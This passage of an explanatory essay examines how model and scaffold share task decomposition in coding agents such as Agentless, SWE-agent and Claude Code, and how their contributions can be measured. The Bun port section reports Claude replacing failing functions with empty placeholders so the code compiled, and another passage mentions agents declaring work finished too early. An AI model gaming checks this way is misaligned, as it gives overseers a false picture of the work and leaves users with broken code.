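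HuggingGPT (2023) handles requests that involve images, speech or video as well as text. *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026) explains that HuggingGPT uses a language model as a controller for other, specialised models. The controller writes a list of tasks, giving each task's type and the other tasks it depends on, so the list amounts to a graph. The model chooses the tasks and their dependencies, but the designers wrote the planning stage that every request passes through and the set of task types the model chooses from.

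ADaPT first tries a task whole and divides it only if that attempt fails, a method *The Default Trap* (2026) summarises as decomposing failed subtasks. People wrote the rule that a failed task is split, but the model judges whether it has failed, so the rule works only if the model judges correctly. If the model claimed to have gathered weather data it had no means of gathering, the task would not be split.

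In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2025), the model decides whether to split a problem before trying to solve it. The prompt tells it to either list subproblems or reply "This is a unit problem". If it lists subproblems, the code asks it the same question about each one. Once the subproblems are small enough, the model solves them and merges the answers.

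In one example, the task is to replace each name in a list with its length plus one, reverse the list and return the first two items. The model labels the replacement step P-1 and writes the next step as "Reverse the list: {P-1}". Because that step refers to P-1, the scheduler, which is ordinary code, finishes P-1 first. The model therefore sets part of the order by writing a dependency, and the scheduler works out the rest.

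When the model divides or solves a subproblem, its prompt contains only that subproblem and some general instructions and examples. This keeps the context short but leaves out what the subproblem is for, so a model working on one piece is unlikely to detect a mistake in the original division. The model can correct mistakes mainly at the merging step, where the prompt allows it to fix errors in the partial answers.

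The study also gives a way to say when splitting is worthwhile. Let φ_u(*n*) be the accuracy of solving a problem of size *n* directly and φ_RDD(*n*) the accuracy of the recursive method. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues predicted a transition point *n*\* such that

φ_RDD(*n*) ≥ φ_u(*n*) for all *n* ≥ *n*\*.

The tests used Llama 3 70B on 100 problems of each size and gave the simpler methods several attempts to keep the amount of computation similar. In one task, the model had to take a particular letter from each word in a list and join the letters together. With examples of this task in the prompt, the recursive method overtook least-to-most prompting somewhere between 20 and 50 words. With only general examples, it overtook ordinary step-by-step reasoning between 10 and 20 words. On a task of replacing words with their lengths and reversing the list, the transition came between five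 and seven words.

Splitting short lists brought no benefit, so the model apparently wasn't very good at recognising problems it shouldn't split. But the transition point depends on how well the model can solve a problem directly, so a threshold written into the code to suit Llama 3 would probably make a stronger model split too often.

### Planning first or planning along the way

Many later agents combine a task list with a ReAct loop. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes the plan-and-execute design, in which one model call divides the task and a ReAct-style agent carries out each part, so the agent doesn't have to keep the record of the entire task in its context.

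Some versions also revise the plan as they go. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025) describes an agent that makes a separate model call after each step to rewrite the rest of the plan. Its developers had trouble restricting the changes to future steps and had to give the model precise instructions to do so.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these arrangements while keeping the model and its available actions the same. In one condition, a plain ReAct agent worked without a written plan. In another, the model chose a type of plan and wrote one, which the ReAct agent received as text. In the last, code enforced the type of plan the model had chosen.

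There were four types of plan. A predefined plan is fixed from the start, while a sequential plan can change after each step. In a hierarchical plan, one model call (the orchestrator) assigns subgoals to other calls. With search, the model writes several plans, the system carries out each one, and a judge picks the most promising run.

The tests used Qwen3.6-35B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-26B on household games, software repair and two sets of web-browsing tasks. Enforcing the plan in code instead of supplying it as text raised success from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. On three of the four benchmarks, agents that received the plan only as text completed the steps in the planned order in 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark.

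This is good evidence that an agent's success can depend on whether the scaffold makes it follow a plan, even when the model writes that plan. But the ALFWorld figure may exaggerate the effect. Search did best there, and some of the improvement may come from getting several tries at the same game before the judge picks one.

Neither planning first nor planning along the way was best for every benchmark and model. Search did best on ALFWorld and hierarchical planning did best on SWE-bench, and the best type sometimes differed between models on the same benchmark.

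Oota and colleagues also tested whether the models could choose the right type for themselves. They ran every type of plan on every task, recording *m*ᵢ,ₚ = 1 if type *p* solved task *i* and 0 if it didn't. The success rate of the best single type over *N* tasks is

*S*\* = maxₚ (1/*N*) Σᵢ *m*ᵢ,ₚ,

whereas a perfect chooser, picking the best type for each task, would score

(1/*N*) Σᵢ maxₚ *m*ᵢ,ₚ,

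which can't be lower than *S*\*. For every combination of model and benchmark, the model's own choices scored below *S*\*. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because nobody knows which single type is best until all the results are in. Even so, using one type for every task would have worked better than letting the model decide. Adding examples of tasks paired with suitable types of plan raised success by between 0.4 and 16 percentage points, so some of the judgement about how to divide a task came from the examples in the prompt.

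## Who divides the work in a coding agent?

Programmers usually fix a bug by finding the faulty code, changing it and testing the change. The designers of a coding agent can write these steps into the program or leave the model to come up with them. Agentless and SWE-agent, two research systems from 2024, took opposite approaches, so they would handle the bug from the first section, an export function that drops the last row of a spreadsheet, quite differently.

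### Agentless fixes the phases in code

*Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) hard-codes the division of work. Its program always runs localisation, then repair, then validation, and the model never decides what to do next.

For the export bug, the program would first give the model the bug report and a tree of the project's file names, and prompt it to list the files that probably need editing. A separate search would find other candidates by comparing the report with the project's code, and the program would keep three files. In the next call, it would show the model only the class and function headings in those files, so that the model could pick the relevant ones. It would then show those parts in full and prompt the model for the exact places to edit. The program would sample four answers to that last prompt and have the model write ten patches for each, 40 in all.

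The model also writes tests meant to reproduce the bug. The program runs them on the unrepaired code, discards any that don't report the bug, and keeps the most common of the rest. It then filters the patches using the project's existing tests and the new test, and submits the patch that occurs most often among those left.

The designers wrote every subgoal in general terms, like "find the file" or "write a test", and the model supplies details such as which file and what to test. This works well if the first diagnosis is right. But if the row goes missing because a module outside the three files closes the file too early, all 40 patches will edit the wrong code, and the program has no step that returns to localisation. *PatchPilot* (2025), which describes a later repair system built partly in response to this problem, notes that Agentless can't refine its diagnosis when its patches fail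 validation.

The model may also fail to achieve a subgoal it is given. Xia and colleagues tested the system on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bug reports from real Python projects. The model produced a test that appeared to reproduce the bug for 213 of them, but only 94 of those tests passed once the developers' fix was applied. Some bug reports don't contain enough information to write a correct test.

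With GPT-4o, Agentless fixed 96 of the 300 bugs (32%) at an average cost of $0.70, while SWE-agent fixed 18.3%. Xia and colleagues argue that the models of the time were prone to error when they had to choose their own actions over 30 or 40 turns, and that one wrong step could spoil all the later ones.

The result fits that argument, but it doesn't isolate the effect of fixing the phases in advance, because Agentless also writes 40 patches and uses tests to choose between them, while SWE-agent submits the outcome of a single run. AutoCodeRover-v2, which Xia and colleagues also class as agent-based, reached 30.7% with GPT-4o. Several commercial systems scored higher than Agentless, the best of them 43%.

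### SWE-agent leaves the order to the model

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the tools instead. The agent runs a ReAct loop. Besides the ordinary Linux shell, the model has commands for searching the project, viewing a file 100 lines at a time and replacing a range of lines. A checker rejects edits that would introduce a syntax error.

Given the export bug, the model might write a script that exports three rows, run it, and get only two. It could then search for the export code and edit the loop. If the script still produced two rows, the program would not stop the model from abandoning the loop and looking at how the file closes.

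Yang and colleagues looked at the commands GPT-4 Turbo used in its successful runs. Each of these runs began with the model either creating a file to reproduce the bug or searching for the relevant code. From the fifth turn on, the model most often edited code and then ran Python. It therefore followed much the same routine as Agentless, though no code required it to.

The routine may have come at least partly from SWE-agent's prompt, which included a demonstration of a complete repair and advised the model to start by replicating the bug. Removing the demonstration but keeping the written advice lowered the score on SWE-bench Lite only from 18.0% to 16.3%. The model could evidently find a workable order without an example to copy, but it may still have relied on the advice.

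The tools also led to subgoals that nobody had written down. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced the search command, which lists all its results together, with one that shows a single match at a time. The model tended to go through every match, sometimes until it ran out of budget or context. Its score fell to 12.0%, below the 15.7% it achieved with no special search command. The model itself came up with the subgoal of looking at the next match, but that subgoal depended on how the search results were displayed.

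With only the shell, GPT-4 Turbo solved 11.0% of the Lite problems, 7 percentage points less than with the full interface. Yang and colleagues highlight a larger gap of 10.7 points, measured against a shell agent that also lacked a demonstration. On the full benchmark of 2,294 problems, SWE-agent solved 12.47%, compared with 3.8% for the best earlier system, which retrieved some files and had the model write a patch in one go.

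Most of the failures don't seem to have come from dividing the task badly. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the 248 failed runs into categories, and its labels matched human labels on 87% of a sample. About half the runs ended in a fix that was wrong or too narrow, which can happen even when the model chooses the right function to edit. Another 23% got stuck in a series of failed edits.

### Workflows and agents

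In December 2024, Anthropic distinguished workflows, in which code sets the steps in advance, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and decides how to use the tools. Many developers have since adopted this distinction. Agentless is a workflow by this definition, and SWE-agent is an agent. *PatchPilot* divides repair systems the same way but calls the two approaches "human-based planning" and "agent-based planning".

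The distinction is about who controls the sequence of steps during a run, not who thought of them. A person wrote SWE-agent's advice to replicate the bug first, but SWE-agent still counts as an agent because the model was free to ignore that advice. In Agentless, the model couldn't skip the reproduction test even if the bug was a spelling mistake in an error message.

Workflows remained in use as models improved. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a family of models for which Nvidia still used a simplified version of Agentless. Fixing the phases let Nvidia focus reinforcement learning on writing the patch, without also training the model to plan a sequence of actions.

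### What happens when only a shell is left?

In 2025, the developers of SWE-agent released a replacement, mini-SWE-agent, without the interface they had built for the original. The new agent runs a simple loop with only a shell and has no special commands for searching or editing. Its agent class is about 100 lines of Python. SWE-bench uses it for a "Bash Only" leaderboard, which is meant to compare models without help from an elaborate scaffold.

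The table lists its results beside those from 2024. Lite and Verified are different selections of problems from the same benchmark, so scores on the two aren't directly comparable.

| Year | Scaffold | Model | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Shell only | GPT-4 Turbo | Lite | 11.0% |
| 2024 | SWE-agent | GPT-4 Turbo | Lite | 18.0% |
| 2024 | SWE-agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Lite | 23.0% |
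| 2024 | Agentless | GPT-4o | Lite | 32.0% |
| 2025 | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | Verified | 65% |
| 2025 | mini-SWE-agent | Gemini 3 Pro | Verified | 74% |
| 2026 | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Opus 4.7 | Verified | 82.0% |

The Gemini score comes from the documentation for *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, and the Opus score from the testing company Vals AI. When Claude Sonnet 4 scored 65%, more elaborate agents were reaching about 70%, so their added complexity apparently raised scores by a few points at most.

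These results are strong evidence that current models can complete a typical bug fix without a program that sets the phases. They are weaker evidence that the models devise the routine unaided, because mini-SWE-agent's default prompt recommends one: read the relevant files, write a script that reproduces the issue, edit the code, run the script again and test edge cases. The designers removed the routine from the code but kept it in the prompt. Running the same models without that part of the prompt would show how much they depend on it.

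Published scores for 2026 models don't allow a clean comparison of minimal and elaborate scaffolds, because nearly all come from mini-SWE-agent. The programmer Simon Willison points out that the SWE-bench leaderboard uses the same system prompt for every model, which is fair to the models but means readers can't use it to judge different scaffolds. One exception in the Vals AI table is Composer 2.5, which scored 79.6% in Cursor's own command-line agent. Claude Sonnet 5 got the same score in mini-SWE-agent, but both the model and the scaffold differ, so the tie is weak evidence about either. Better comparisons may follow, because the research group Epoch AI added Claude Code and Codex as scaffolds in February 2026, according to the change log for its *SWE-bench Verified*.

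The best available evidence on this question comes from the DeReAct study by Vohra and colleagues, which tested models from 2025. Its full design combines the Context Manager's completion check with a component that can block an action before it runs. Compared with a plain ReAct agent, this design raised the SWE-bench Verified score by 7.0 percentage points for Qwen3-Coder and 5.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but made almost no difference for Claude Opus 4.5 (−0.3).

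That pattern would make sense if elaborate scaffolds mainly compensate for what a model does badly. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the company's own scaffolds encode assumptions about what Claude can't do on its own. For example, it reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as its context filled up, so engineers added a feature that resets the context. It says the assumption that the model needed these resets was out of date with Opus 4.5.

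Models that score high on short repairs may also differ widely on longer work. DeepSWE is a newer benchmark whose tasks are written from scratch, so models are less likely to have seen the answers in training. Epoch AI confirms that all current DeepSWE results come from mini-SWE-agent. *DeepSWE Measuring frontier coding agents* reports that at launch GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 54% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 10%. On the SWE-bench problems, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were only about three points apart in the same scaffold. Because the scaffold does so little, most of their 44-point gap on DeepSWE presumably comes from the models, though it could reflect their skill at writing code as much as their ability to divide the work.

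### To-do lists, plan modes and skill files

Commercial coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents in Anthropic's sense, because the model chooses each action. Some of their features dictate subgoals, some prompt the model to form them, and some only record them.

| Feature | Who writes the subgoals | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| To-do or plan tool | The model | Records them |
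| Plan mode | The model, with corrections from the user | Prompts the model to form them |
| Subagents | The orchestrating model, for each assignment | Prompts the model to form them |
| Instruction files | Usually the user or the user's team | Dictates some of them, in words |
| Skill files | Whoever wrote the skill | Dictates a procedure once the model opens the file |

A to-do tool lets the model write a list of steps and mark each one as pending, in progress or done. The program stores the list and shows it to the user, but doesn't carry out the items or check them. Bolin's account of the Codex loop, discussed in the first section, includes a plan tool of this kind. The tool resembles AutoGPT's plan field, but the model doesn't have to fill it in at every step. The tool's instructions encourage a list for longer tasks, so it prompts the model to plan as well as recording the plan. The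 list stays in the context, so it can also influence later steps.

Plan mode has a stronger effect. The model can read and search the project but can't edit anything until it has presented a plan and the user has approved it. For the export bug, the model might propose reproducing the fault, correcting the loop and running the tests. The user could add that the same loop exists in the PDF export. The scaffold makes the model plan before acting but has no influence on the plan's content.

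With subagents, the main model acts as an orchestrator and writes assignments for separate model calls, each with its own context. People can define specialised subagents in advance, such as one for reviewing code. The main model still decides when to use them, but it is more likely to plan a review when a reviewer is available, much as AutoGPT's tweet command probably led GPT-4 to plan a tweet.

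Instruction files, called CLAUDE.md in Claude Code and AGENTS.md in Codex, hold a project's standing rules. The scaffold loads them before the work begins. A line such as "Run the full test suite before you finish" is a subgoal that a person wrote, although the model might not follow it. Skill files hold longer procedures for particular kinds of work. According to AI Engineer (2026), a conference for developers, they load in stages. The model first receives a short description of the skill, then the body if it needs it, then any supporting files or code. The model therefore chooses whether to use the procedure, but the person who wrote the skill has already chosen the steps.

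By these standards, the products mostly leave the model to divide a task, unless the user has written down the steps. The same product can therefore behave very differently in two projects. An agent with no instruction files has to work out how to test an export. If a project has a skill file with a ten-step release procedure, the model has little to decide except when to start the release.

### A feature list for later sessions

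Some tasks are too large for one context, and a new session starts with no memory of the last. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to a software project staffed by engineers working in shifts, each of whom arrives knowing nothing about the previous shift. According to ZenML's summary, *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development*, agents without extra help left features incomplete, repeated work or declared the project finished too early.

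Anthropic's solution was to give the first session a different job. An "initializer" receives a broad request, such as building a clone of the messaging service Slack, writes a list of features to a file, and sets up a version history and a progress file. In later sessions, a coding agent reads these files, works on one feature, and leaves notes for the next session. Maxim AI's *The Discipline Layer* reports that the list for a copy of Anthropic's chat website had more than 200 features.

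The model writes this feature list, but the designers decided that it should write one first and that each session should take a single item from it. Later sessions take the listed features as given, even if they use the same model as the first. If the initializer writes "the user can export a table" but doesn't mention empty tables, a coding agent might well build the export and mark it done without handling them.

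Writing the list once, at the start, keeps it from growing endlessly as BabyAGI's did, and gives the agent a clear point at which to stop. It also makes later work depend heavily on the first session. In a later design, Anthropic split the work between a planner, a generator that writes the code and an evaluator. The model still divides the task, but a separate call from the one that built a part now judges whether that part is finished.

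### What the user has already divided

Users often do part of the decomposition when they write the request. A user who writes "The export function drops the last row" has identified the function to look at, while one who writes "My spreadsheets come out wrong" leaves the agent to find it.

Xia and colleagues read the bug reports for all 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite. The report included the exact fix in 4.3% of problems, proposed a misleading solution in another 5%, and lacked information critical to solving the problem in 10%. A model that copies a fix from the report gets the same credit as one that reproduces the bug and traces it through four files. These proportions are too small to overturn the results, but they show that a benchmark score can include some planning by the people who reported the bugs.

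Tests can supply even more, because a failing test gives the agent a place to start and a way to know when to stop. A suite with 50 failing tests is practically a to-do list, and so is a detailed specification for a new product. In all these cases, the subgoals come from neither the model nor the scaffold, unless "scaffold" means everything that enters the context. That definition is too broad to be useful, since it would include the user's request.

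### The Bun port

A large project from May 2026 shows all these contributions at once. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, originally written in the language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it into Rust, a language whose compiler rules out many memory errors. The original had 535,496 lines of code, and Sumner estimates the job would have taken a small team a year. It took 11 days with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 and about 50 "dynamic workflows" in Claude Code. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so this isn't an independent account.

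Sumner made the largest decisions before any Rust code was written. He chose to translate everything at once instead of piece by piece, and to keep the new code as close to the old as possible. He then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how Zig patterns should map onto Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* treats this preparation as the first step of the project.

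He also defined the phases, which were writing the guide, translating every file, fixing the compiler errors, getting basic commands such as `bun test` to work, and finally getting the full test suite to pass. Each phase repeated a short cycle in which one Claude did a piece of work, at least two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the reasoning behind them.

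Neither Sumner nor Claude had to devise most of the individual tasks. During translation, each of the 1,448 Zig files was a task. Splitting the new code into about 100 packages then exposed around 16,000 compiler errors, which the workflow grouped by package and divided among 64 Claudes. After that, the failing tests became the tasks. Two days after the full suite first ran on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

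Claude wrote the workflows at Sumner's request. He would ask for, say, a workflow that fixed every compiler error, and Claude would write the loop. Claude thus wrote the part of the scaffold that determined what dozens of other model calls worked on. But Sumner chose the general design of these loops, and he seems to have specified some of them closely. His prompt for the analysis of how long each piece of memory should last set out the order of the steps and the number of reviewers.

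Claude decided more of the plan in a few places. The code had circular dependencies, in which two packages each need the other, and Sumner's attempt to remove them beforehand had not gone far enough. He ran one workflow to decide where the affected code should go and record the decisions, and a second to move the code. The model calls in the first workflow thus produced the plan for the second, as an initializer does when it writes a feature list.

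Sumner was largely responsible for revising the process. Two minutes into the full translation, several Claudes began running version-control commands that interfered with each other's work, so Sumner asked Claude to change the workflow to prohibit those commands. Later, given the subgoal of getting every package to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders. The code then compiled, but this defeated the purpose of the exercise. Sumner added a rule for the reviewers to reject code that needed a long comment to justify a workaround, and the problem stopped within hours.

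Going by who made the choices, Sumner divided the port into phases, the existing files and tests determined the tasks in most phases, and Claude divided the tasks into edits. This doesn't show that Claude needed that much direction, because there is no run with less direction to compare. Sumner says he deliberately avoided simply asking for a rewrite with no mistakes. The port was also unusually easy to divide, since the old program specified what every part of the new one should do and a suite of about a million assertions could check it.

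## Can the contributions of model and scaffold be measured separately?

Measuring how much the model or the scaffold contributed takes at least two runs that differ in only one component, and the Bun port happened only once. Even with such runs, a single figure for the model's share makes sense only if the effects of model and scaffold are additive, and in agents they often aren't.

### What one component adds

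Jung and Son (2026), in *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, define the marginal contribution of component *i* as

Δᵢ = Φ(*H*) − Φ(*H*₋ᵢ),

where Φ(*H*) is the agent's performance with the complete scaffold *H*, and *H*₋ᵢ is the same scaffold with component *i* removed or replaced by something neutral. If a coding agent fixes 60% of bugs with a testing step and 45% without it, the marginal contribution of that step is 15 percentage points.

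Ablation can measure the contributions separately only if a researcher can remove one component without altering the others. In Agentless, the reproduction test has its own model call, so a researcher can delete that call without changing the rest of the program. In a single call of a ReAct loop, the model may interpret the last result, judge whether a subgoal is finished, choose the next one and write the command. If the researcher deletes the sentence in the prompt about judging completion, the model may also choose different subgoals, because everything it writes depends on the whole prompt. The change in the score then mixes the two effects. Jung and Son conclude that end-to-end results alone can't identify the separate contributions in such a design. The ReAct ablations had this problem, because removing the thoughts from the exemplars affected several jobs at once.

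Researchers can more easily separate two scaffold changes that were made together. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that tries to improve scaffolds by rewriting their code and reading the logs. It started from a scaffold that scored 64.4% on a set of command-line tasks. Its first two attempts each combined a code repair with a new prompt that told the model to clean up after itself, and they scored 58.9% and 57.8%. The agent identified the prompt as the likely cause because both attempts used it. It then tested the code repairs with the old prompt, and the score rose to 63.3%. Researchers can't make a comparable edit to separate judging from choosing when one call does both.

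The model's own contribution is also hard to measure. Most scaffolds can do nothing without a model, so researchers usually compare a strong model with a weak one. The difference in performance measures the value of the upgrade, which depends on how capable the weak model was.

### A worked example

Suppose a weak and a strong model each attempt 100 tasks, first alone and then in a scaffold. The scores are invented.

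| | Alone | In the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10 | 30 |
| Strong model | 50 | 55 |

Moving from the weak model alone to the strong model in the scaffold gains 45 points. If the developer upgrades the model first, the model brings 40 points and the scaffold 5. If the developer adds the scaffold first, the scaffold brings 20 and the model 25. Neither order is more correct than the other, so one solution is to average them:

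model: (40 + 25) / 2 = 32.5

scaffold: (5 + 20) / 2 = 12.5

Game theorists call this average the Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it as a fair way to divide what a group earns together. The two shares add up to the full 45-point gain. But a developer would never see the scaffold add 12.5 points, because it adds 20 with the weak model and 5 with the strong one.

Now suppose the four scores are 0, 0, 0 and 60, so that only the strong model in the scaffold solves anything. Whichever part the developer adds last gets credit for all 60 points, and averaging gives each part 30.

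Two very different agents could produce those scores. In one, the strong model works out how to divide each task but needs the scaffold's tools to touch any files. In the other, people have written the whole division into the scaffold, and only the strong model can carry out the steps. Both agents would give the same even split, so the split doesn't show where task decomposition happens.

In real results, a scaffold can help one model and hurt another. *LongHarness Bench* (2026) compares models' scores on long-context reasoning problems when they answer directly, in one call, and when they work in several scaffolds. The small model Qwen3.8-27B scored 0% directly and 38.5% in a scaffold called OpenCode. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60% directly and 40.5% in OpenCode. The averaging method would attribute 9.5 points to OpenCode and 31 to the better model, even though OpenCode lowered the better model's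 score by 19.5 points.

Another scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, fits the first invented example more closely. It raised GLM-5.3's score from 9.5% to 42.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 60% to 68%. GPT-5.6 Sol's smaller gain combines opposite effects on different tasks. Its accuracy rose from 44% to 100% at finding an odd memo among many, but fell from 58% to 42% on a constraint-solving task.

### Lewontin on apportioning causes

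The evolutionary geneticist Richard Lewontin addressed the same problem in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974), which criticised attempts to divide human traits between genes and environment. He imagined two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting each man's bricks fairly measures his contribution, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to measure their contributions by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks.

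If a scaffold added 20 points to any model's score, those points could be credited to the scaffold. But when an agent scores 60 only with both a strong model and the scaffold, there is no useful way to divide the 60 points between them.

Lewontin also explained that an analysis of variance measures how much of the variation in a particular population is associated with variation in each cause. The result can change with the population, even if the causes work in the same way. In the 0, 0, 0 and 60 case, if a benchmark includes only the strong model, with and without the scaffold, all the variation in scores is associated with the scaffold. If it includes both models but always uses the scaffold, all the variation is associated with the model.

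This is a problem for the usual way of comparing scaffold and model effects, which relies on ranges of scores. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) recommends splitting up the variance in benchmark results, and reports a 9.5-point range between scaffolds that all used Claude Opus 4.5. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) collects several other ranges. On the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, five scaffolds with the same model spanned 4.9 points, while twelve models in the same scaffold spanned 16.8.

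The range of scores depends partly on which models and scaffolds are tested. Twelve models offer more chances of an extreme score than five scaffolds do, and adding one very poor model would widen the range without changing the other models' scores. The ranges therefore don't establish that models matter more than three times as much as scaffolds. Another study in the same collection found a 27.4-point range between five scaffolds on one model. In that study, one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one, so some of the apparent difference between scaffolds may come from how carefully each was connected to the benchmark.

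*What Does a Harness Buy?* also points out that most of these results come from single runs. An unchanged agent's results vary somewhat from run to run, and without knowing by how much, nobody can tell whether a gap of a few points between scaffolds is due to chance.

The effect of a scaffold can also vary between models that are about equally good. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models in five scaffolds on 156 cases about the conduct rules for banks. Averaged over the models, the scaffolds scored between 87.3% and 92.1%. The model qwen3.8-flash-next had the highest score of the four in a scaffold with a reviewer (93.6%), but the lowest in one where it had to search for the policy (82.1%). For deepseek-v4.1-flash, the choice of scaffold made no detectable difference. The evidence that the effect varies by model is only suggestive (*p* = 0.07), but it is a good reason not to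 rely on the average.

Developers can still measure how much a particular scaffold adds to a particular model on particular tasks, which is usually what they need to know. Zhu and colleagues make a similar point with a wind tunnel, where a measurement of a wing's lift is valid for the airflow in the test but doesn't guarantee the same lift elsewhere.

### Causes that permit and causes that specify

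Two causes may both be necessary but contribute in different ways. The philosophers of science C. Kenneth Waters, in *Causes That Make a Difference* (2007), and James Woodward, in *Causation in Biology* (2010), developed this idea to explain why biologists treat DNA as special among the many causes of what happens in a cell.

Woodward compares a radio's on-off switch with its tuning dial. Both affect what comes out of the speaker, but the switch only determines whether there is any sound, while the dial selects the station. Waters gives the example of bacteria copying DNA into RNA. The enzyme that does the copying is essential, but differences between RNA sequences come from differences in the DNA. In more complex organisms, other molecules cut and rejoin the RNA after copying, so the final sequence depends on them as well as on the DNA.

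Much of a scaffold lets the agent act without influencing which subgoal it chooses. If the program can't run shell commands, the coding agent won't reproduce the export bug, but the code that runs commands can just as easily run a test, a search or something useless. The prompt is also part of the scaffold, and it can influence the choice of subgoal. Replacing "write a failing test first" with "read the exporting code first" might well change the agent's first subgoal to match. The model has both roles too. Its weights help select the subgoal, but its ability to produce valid commands only lets the agent act on it, as Vicuna's failure with AutoGPT's reply format showed.

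The distinction explains why a large drop in an ablation can be misleading. Removing the shell would cut a coding agent's score to almost nothing, but that wouldn't mean the shell had been choosing the subgoals. To find out what specifies the subgoals, researchers would need to vary a component over several settings and check whether the subgoals change to match, but most experiments report only whether the agent succeeded.

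Some components fall in between. SWE-agent's search tool, which showed one match at a time, prompted a subgoal without stating it. In the Meta-Harness search, the most successful new scaffold ran a single command before the first model call and added a description of the computer's setup to the prompt. This was meant to save the model several steps of exploration. It makes some subgoals unnecessary without telling the model what to do instead.

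### Battleship with the planning in code

Jung and Son moved the planning from the model into code, where they could switch parts of it on and off. Their agent played a version of Battleship on an 8 × 8 board with 14 hidden ship cells. It had 40 shots and 15 questions, and some of what it learned from them was wrong. Each version of the agent played 54 games, three on each of 18 boards.

The simplest version kept 500 guesses about where the ships might be, updated them after each shot and fired at the cell most likely to contain a ship. The next version added planning. It simulated each possible shot or question to see how much the result would narrow the guesses, and it saved some questions for late in the game. Further versions could also revise the strategy when predictions went wrong, first with revisions written in code and then with revisions from a small language model. For comparison,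 several models played without any of this code.

| Player | Turns with a model call | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Code that tracks ship positions | 0% | 50.0% |
| With planning added | 0% | 74.1% |
| With revision added but switched off | 0% | 57.4% |
| With revision switched on | 0% | 55.6% |
| With revisions from a small model | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout alone | 100% | 0% |
| gpt-5-nano alone | 100% | 29.6% |
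| gpt-5-mini alone | 100% | 77.8% |

Planning in code won 13 more games than tracking alone, without calling a model. The 95% confidence intervals that Jung and Son print for the two versions overlap slightly (37.1% to 62.9% and 61.1% to 83.9%), although they say the intervals don't overlap. The improvement is still unlikely to be due to chance, but 54 games are too few to tell how large it is.

Jung and Son conclude that the scaffold accounts for most of the agent's performance and the model for only a little. That is a fair description of their agent, but it is weaker evidence about models in general. Alone, gpt-5-mini won two more games than the planning code, so either code or weights can supply the necessary skill. No version of the agent combined gpt-5-mini with the planning code, so the results don't show whether either adds anything to the other. The model that contributed little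 was a small one running on a local machine, and it acted only when a rule in the code allowed it to. Jung and Son acknowledge that a larger model might give a different result.

The layers after planning lowered the number of wins. Adding the revision mechanism reduced wins by nine, even with the mechanism switched off. That version also had new rules about when to ask questions, and the average fell from 11.9 questions per game to 8.0, so the comparison changed two things at once. The order of the layers also matters. Jung and Son measured planning by adding it to a simple agent, but their formula requires removing it from the complete one, and the two figures could differ, as in the invented example.

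The study is also more about choosing moves than dividing a task. The code compares possible next moves and looks one step ahead. The closest it comes to using subgoals is a plan, written by people, to use early questions to narrow the search area and later ones to finish off a group of hits. Battleship suits this approach unusually well because a program can list possible ship positions and calculate what each question would reveal. The approach is harder to apply to a faulty export function, where a program can't list everything that might be wrong in the same way.

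Jung and Son mention an earlier study with a different division of labour, in which Llama-4-Scout wrote questions as small programs and a scaffold calculated the probabilities. Together they scored 0.764 for targeting on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.353 for the same model alone in Jung and Son's games. The boards were different, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the model may have been useful for thinking of questions even though it played poorly on its own.

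### A good plan against shuffled words

Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, tested whether the content of a plan helps, rather than just the presence of extra text. Their agents handled retail customer service requests, such as returns and order changes, using tools that alter a simulated store's records. A hidden check of the outcome determined whether each attempt succeeded.

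In one condition, the agent received a plan written for that task, with its subgoals and the dependencies between them. In the control condition, it received the same number of words from the store's policy, shuffled into nonsense and given the same label. This design varies what the text specifies while keeping its length and position in the prompt the same, which a comparison with no plan would not do.

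Across 265 matched pairs of runs, covering four models and 23 tasks, the real plans raised the success rate by 7.17 percentage points over shuffled text (90% interval, 1.15 to 13.36). The shuffled text didn't seem to lower the success rate compared with no added text, so the gain wasn't just the result of a harmful control.

The benefit varied a good deal. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen Turbo each gained about 13 points, Doubao Pro gained 4 and Kimi lost 1. Qwen and Kimi had succeeded about equally often without a plan (around 10% and 12%), so a model's success rate alone doesn't predict whether it will benefit. A fifth model, MiniMax Text, solved nothing with either text. A plan may help only a model that can carry it out, but MiniMax may also have failed for an unrelated reason.

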